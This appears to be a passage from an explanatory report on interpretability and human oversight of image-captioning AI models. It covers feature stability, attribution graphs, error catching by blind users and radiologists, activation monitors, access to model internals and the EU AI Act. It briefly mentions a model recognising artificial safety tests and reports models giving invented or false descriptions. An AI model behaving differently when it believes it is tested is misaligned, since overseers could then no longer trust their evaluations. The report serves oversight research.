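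Training the same kind of autoencoder again can also produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights and found that 30% of about 131,000 features in one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B were shared between runs. Top-k autoencoders were less repeatable than an older type. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of stable features fell as more features were active at a time, from about 64% with 64 active to 56% with 128 and almost none with 256.

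If each feature had a 64% chance of reappearing, independently of the others, a path through three features would reappear only 26% of the time. The features in a graph are probably more stable, because they are chosen for having the most influence. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually. Neither study of Gemma 3 4B reports a second training run, so we don't know whether the hand and planet features would reappear.

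### Larger models and automatic labels

Most of the tools for tracing larger models already exist. Ameisen and colleagues trained up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and applied them to text. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights, so outside researchers no longer have to train their own. But Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

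Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter. A feature in an ordinary transcoder contributes only to its own layer's output, so the same concept can appear again in layer after layer. Yang and colleagues often saw near-duplicate visual features for this reason. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that this cut the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the shorter path may hide steps that the real model takes. The computation needed to train cross-layer transcoders is another obstacle. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run on a language model with 1 billion weights as the first open one at that scale.

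The best reason for optimism is that AI models can now do much of the work of annotating attribution graphs, which takes one to two hours per graph by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature and group the descriptions. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. They tested the method on the language model Gemma 2 2B, using 100 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 97 cases, it found a group for the intermediate step, which is Texas in this example. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, which confirmed that Gemma used them.

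The automatic groups also matched or beat human ones when another AI model tried to identify a group's members from its description. The program has an advantage on this test because it formed its groups from such descriptions, while people also consider where a feature occurs and what it connects to. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show how the model calculated.

Patel and colleagues also had the program annotate 1,000 graphs, more than people could have read by hand, and had a second model pick the ten most interesting, two of which were worth reporting. A similar search through graphs of wrong captions might reveal recurring causes, such as the shortcut from "hand" to "five". But the program started from text examples already available for each feature. For pictures, finding such examples is the most demanding step, and the resulting labels are less reliable.

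## What human oversight of captioning models can achieve

Tracing a single caption through Gemma 3 4B takes hours of computing, so most oversight relies on much simpler methods. People can check a caption against the picture, read the model's explanation of it, or use software that monitors the model's activations and issues warnings.

Checking a caption works if the person can see the picture, knows enough to judge the caption and pays attention every time. An explanation helps if it lets people tell when the answer is wrong, but it may not, because models often leave out a cue that changed their answer. Monitoring requires access to the model's activations and alarms accurate enough that people keep acting on them.

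### People who cannot check by sight

Many blind and low-vision people use AI descriptions every day, and *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) points out that they can't independently check whether the descriptions are accurate.

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photo in one sentence, and users could then ask questions about it. The researchers compared the descriptions and answers with the photos to find out how often the descriptions were wrong.

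Of 551 descriptions, 91.8% contained nothing false. The answers to follow-up questions were much less accurate. Of the 468 answers the app gave, 122 (26%) were at least partly false. The paper reports 22.2% because it also counts 81 questions that the photos could answer but the app left unanswered. For questions about printed text and graphics, the figure was 54 of 118 (46%). Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg or a wrong cooking time.

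The participants rated only 26 of 446 completed diary entries as "slightly trustworthy" or worse, usually when they could check the answer immediately or ask a sighted person. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mold. The app said no, but a friend nearby could see the mold. The study didn't measure how many errors the participants caught. With 122 false answers and only 26 low ratings, many errors probably went unnoticed, although a person may notice an error and still give a middling rating. The participants were all experienced users, and beginners might notice fewer errors.

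Captioning models are more likely to make errors on poor photos. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind people. The best model identified 98% of products in clear photos but only 75% in photos that were blurred, rotated or badly framed. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 69% when photos had several of these problems. Sighted people could still recognize all the products. A blind user may not know that a photo is blurred and that its description is therefore less reliable.

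The researchers also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users. More than half rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person, and 45% said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. Some had caught errors through experience, such as when the AI named a medicine they knew they had never had. One respondent's app described canned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic.

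Garg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hong and Kacorri in which blind participants using a prototype that recognized food items caught only about half of its errors, even after several attempts. This is the closest these studies come to measuring how often blind users catch errors, but the prototype was much simpler than current models.

Comparing several descriptions of a picture can help people spot unreliable claims. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out such claims about nine difficult pictures. For each picture, participants got one description, nine descriptions (three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), or a version in which software had merged the nine and marked where they disagreed. The table gives totals over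 45 trials for each of these three formats.

| What participants received | Incorrect claims found | Speculative claims found | Sound claims wrongly flagged | Average rating of reliability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 7 | 11 | 5 | 5.78 |
| Nine descriptions | 42 | 27 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Merged descriptions | 63 | 28 | 13 | 3.93 |

With the merged version, participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims as with a single description, and their judgments were slightly more accurate. Excluding matters of opinion, 88% of the flagged claims were unreliable, compared with 78% for single descriptions. The share of errors they caught may not have risen as much, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one and the researchers didn't report how many there were to find.

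When participants given several descriptions flagged a claim, the reason was almost always that the models disagreed about it. With a single description, the most common reason was a lack of detail, which is a poor guide to accuracy because a short description can be correct and a detailed one invented. Comparing models doesn't reveal a mistake that they all make, and shared mistakes are quite possible if the models learned similar patterns from similar data.

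### Clinicians who edit AI drafts

Radiologists can see the image and are trained to judge it, so their work is a better test of what human checking can achieve. The best field evidence is encouraging. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied a 12-hospital system where a model drafted X-ray reports and radiologists edited them. It compared 11,980 reports written with drafts to an equal number that the same radiologists had written earlier without drafts.

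The drafts reduced the average time per report from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the others. They edited the drafts substantially, with a median number of word changes equal to 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays.

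Corrections are a weak measure of quality because they include only errors that someone noticed afterwards. There were also so few that the study can't rule out an increase of more than half in the correction rate. The blind ratings are better evidence. Neither measure shows what share of errors the editors caught, since the researchers didn't count the errors in the drafts, but any errors the editors missed weren't frequent enough to make the reports measurably worse.

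A second prospective study, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, found that junior radiologists who edited AI drafts produced better reports than colleagues who wrote their own, with average quality scores of 4.36 and 4.12. A senior radiologist then revised every report before anyone used it, so both radiologists had to miss an error for it to remain in the final report.

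Good results are easier to achieve when the AI drafts are close to human quality. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists judged that 95.4% of AI-written reports and 97.0% of the original human ones contained no critical errors. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which radiologists accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of reports by other radiologists. If a hospital's drafts are this good, its final reports could look fine on average even if the people editing them caught few errors.

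Planted errors give a more direct measure. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists searched reports for errors without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted, 2.7 with three or four, and 4.2 with five to seven. If each group averaged the midpoint of its range, the radiologists logged about 87%, 77% and 70% as many errors as were planted. These are only rough catch rates, because some of the logged errors may not have been planted. The radiologists raised few false alarms, logging only 3 errors in 32 readings of reports with none planted.

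Those radiologists knew they were looking for errors. In ordinary work, they also have to finish the report, and most drafts give them no reason for suspicion. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) came closer to ordinary work in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, where they planted one to three errors in half of the drafts for 20 chest scans. The final reports averaged 0.27 significant errors with drafts and 0.38 without. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and with only three readers the study could easily have missed a harmful effect. Four of the researchers also worked for a radiology AI company.

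### When the AI is wrong

Studies that look only at cases where the AI is wrong are less reassuring. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

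A newer study compared radiologists with and without AI on the same kinds of cases. Radiologists using the AI found 39% of the cancers it missed, while those working alone found 71% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Only 14 mammograms had cancers the AI missed, so the exact gap is uncertain. Both experiments used ratings or marks on images instead of written reports, and the errors were far more common than a hospital would accept. They still show that when an AI misses a problem, a person using it may miss it too, even if they would have found it alone.

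These findings are compatible with the good results from hospitals. Drafts that are usually right save time and sometimes remind the reader of a finding, and these benefits can outweigh the harm from the few wrong ones. But average results don't show what happens with the wrong drafts, which oversight is meant to catch.

People can also make a good draft worse. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), readers were more accurate when they started from AI-prefilled reports, but they were still less accurate than the model alone. If both accuracy figures come from the same X-rays, the readers' changes made the drafts less accurate overall.

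Growing trust in AI reports is hard to interpret. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, five radiologists in a study of 756 chest X-rays accepted more AI reports without changes over time. They may have learned that the drafts were good, or they may have begun to check them less carefully. Planting a few known errors in routine drafts would show which explanation is right, as long as someone removed the errors before the reports reached patients.

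An invented example shows how error rates and catch rates combine. Suppose a model writes 1,000 captions, 3% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors:

errors that get through = 1,000 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.60) = 12

Halving the model's error rate would reduce the number of uncaught errors from 12 to 6, and so would raising the reviewers' catch rate to 80%. But the two rates may not be independent. If the better model made 15 errors and its reviewers relaxed and caught just 20% of them, 12 would still get through.

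### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Explanations could help by showing reviewers where to look, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested both possibilities with 85 healthcare workers who judged AI advice about chest X-rays. Some received a written explanation, some a heat map highlighting parts of the image, and some both. Written explanations led people to rely too much on the advice, and adding a heat map reduced this overreliance.

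Heat maps alone are not a dependable safeguard. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians were much less accurate on chest X-rays that the AI got wrong, whether they had a heat map, only the AI's answer or no AI at all. Those X-rays may have been harder. The paper also concludes that heat maps made expert readers less accurate. A heat map may show that the model used the left lung, but not whether it interpreted the shadow there correctly. A blind person also can't use it unless someone turns it into sound, touch or words.

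Highlighting worked better in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026). The model answers questions about documents and draws a rectangle around the place where it found the answer. People could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and could often recover the right answer from the highlighted regions alone. The task probably explains much of the difference. Judging a highlighted patch of lung takes years of training, but if a question is about the total on an invoice and the rectangle surrounds the date, anyone who can read the page can see the error.

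For people who can't see the picture, another model can check the explanation. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, score an explanation in two ways. To measure visual fidelity, a language model turns the explanation's claims into K yes-or-no questions and a second model answers them from the picture:

visual fidelity = number of "yes" answers / K

The other score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. It is the probability that the explanation implies the chosen answer, divided by the sum of those probabilities for all the answers.

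In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photo was taken at noon and cited a clock and the shadows. Half of the explanation's visual claims passed the check, so fidelity was 0.50. The explanation implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also implied the correct answer, "afternoon", with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01. Contrastiveness was therefore about 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57. The user can take the low product of the two scores, 0.29, as a reason to be careful, even though the explanation sounds sensible.

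When participants who couldn't see the pictures received this combined score with each explanation, their judgments of the model's answers were 11.1 percentage points more accurate, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. The scores worked worst on questions that blind people had asked about their own photos. There, GPT-4o's wrong answers had slightly higher combined scores on average than its right ones, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The default checker was also GPT-4o, so it may have made some of the same mistakes as the answering model.

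### What an internal monitor's alarms are worth

A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on how convincing an answer sounds. The single-activation probe in *Mirage Probes* was right 61% of the time for Qwen3-VL-32B on test sets where half of the answers were mirage-like. In practice, such answers would probably be rarer, so a larger share of the probe's alarms would be false.

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 answers are ungrounded, meaning they don't rely on the picture, and that the monitor is right 61% of the time on both grounded and ungrounded answers.

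| | Ungrounded answers | Grounded answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30.5 | 370.5 | 401 |
| No alarm | 19.5 | 579.5 | 599 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 8% of the alarms (30.5 of 401) are true. A reviewer would have to check two fifths of all the answers to find three fifths of the ungrounded ones, while checking the same number at random would find about two fifths of them. At the same 5% base rate, the monitor would need to be 95% accurate on both grounded and ungrounded answers for half of its alarms to be true.

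A weak monitor can still be useful for ranking. If a hospital can give only some reports a second reading, it can start with those with the highest scores. Combining several signals may also help, provided they don't all fail on the same answers.

Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers to the same kind of question with and without the images, which requires no access to activations. If removing the images hardly changes how often the model gives each answer, it isn't basing its answers on them. This comparison could reveal a badly grounded system before deployment, but it wouldn't show which individual answers to distrust.

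### Who can inspect which models

Nearly all studies of how models process images and video internally used open-weight models, mostly small ones such as Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5. The leading commercial models are closed, so only the companies that own them can check whether a finding about Gemma also applies to their models.

| Person | The picture | The model's written reasoning | Activations |
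|---|---|---|---|
| Blind user of a description app | can't see it | whatever the app provides | no |
| Hospital or app company that rents a closed model | yes | often only a summary | no |
| Researcher with an open-weight model | yes | yes | yes |
| Developer of a closed model | yes, in its own tests | yes | yes |

The people who check captions usually have no access to the model's internals, while the people who do have access rarely see the individual case. A hospital that needs to inspect activations can choose an open-weight model or train its own. Huang and colleagues studied a model with only about 211 million weights, trained on the hospital system's own data, but they evaluated its reports and not its activations.

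For closed models, much of the public information comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe their safety tests. In its card for GPT-4V, its 2023 vision model, OpenAI described the model inventing details in images, attempts to identify people, and unreliable readings of medical scans. OpenAI stated that the model wasn't fit for any medical function. It also reported that Be My Eyes, which used the model in its description app, warned people not to rely on it for prescriptions or allergens. Many of the blind users surveyed two years later said they would rely on AI for medication labels.

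Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, included an analysis of the model's internals. Researchers compared activations from different stages of training and suppressed some of them to see whether the model's recognition of artificial tests affected its behavior. This shows that a developer can use such methods before releasing a commercial model. But the analysis covered the model's behavior in safety tests and didn't examine how it describes pictures.

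### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, its known limitations, the circumstances that could make it unsafe, the arrangements for human oversight and, where appropriate, any features that help explain its output.

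Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse the output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, which the mammogram experiments demonstrated. Neither article requires anyone to be able to read the model's activations.

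Whether these duties apply to a captioning model depends on its purpose. Software that drafts diagnostic reports will usually be high-risk, because European law generally treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A model is also likely to be high-risk if its provider intends it to monitor students for cheating in exams, infer people's emotions or help police evaluate evidence. An app that describes photos for blind people isn't listed as high-risk, even though its users are less able to check the output than a radiologist is. Its provider has lighter duties, such as making clear to users that they are dealing with an AI.

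In the original Act, the high-risk duties apply from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The dates that currently apply are in the latest consolidated text of the Act.

### Whether oversight needs readable internals

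Some researchers argue that people can't properly oversee a model whose workings they can't understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design, because explanations added afterwards can misdescribe how the model decided. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that developers need to understand the internals of powerful models before relying on them widely. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) also describe opaque decisions as a safety risk, though they note that explanations can increase or reduce trust.

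Captioning gives this position some support. Two models can write the same correct caption, one using the picture itself and the other relying on what such pictures usually show. The second will fail when the picture is unusual, as Gemma did with the six-fingered hand. A test with only ordinary hands would have missed the problem, but a researcher who found the shortcut inside the model could have predicted it.

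Others answer that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors use drugs they don't fully understand because trials have shown that they work. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current explanation methods can't justify an individual medical decision, and that thorough testing is a better safeguard. Hospitals trust radiologists on the basis of training, exams and reviews of past work, without examining how their brains reach a diagnosis. The field study of X-ray drafts evaluated the combination of radiologist and model in much the same way.

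One limit of testing is that it can miss rare errors. If a model makes no serious errors in n independent test cases, the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. After 3,000 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such cases.

Second, the test cases have to resemble the real ones. A developer who tested only clear product photos would overestimate how well the model works for blind users. A hospital can test a model on its own scanners and patients and repeat the test after each update. The maker of a general assistant has a much harder task, because users may send any picture.

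For captioning today, the case for testing models is stronger than the case for inspecting their internals. Tests have measured how often models invent details, how much blurred photos reduce their accuracy and how often people miss their errors. Tests also work on closed models. Internal methods have explained some individual errors, but the available monitors are too inaccurate to rely on, and a readable graph of how a model produced one caption may not apply to the next. This assessment could change if researchers showed that an internal monitor, running on a model in use, caught errors that both reviewers and behavioral tests had missed.
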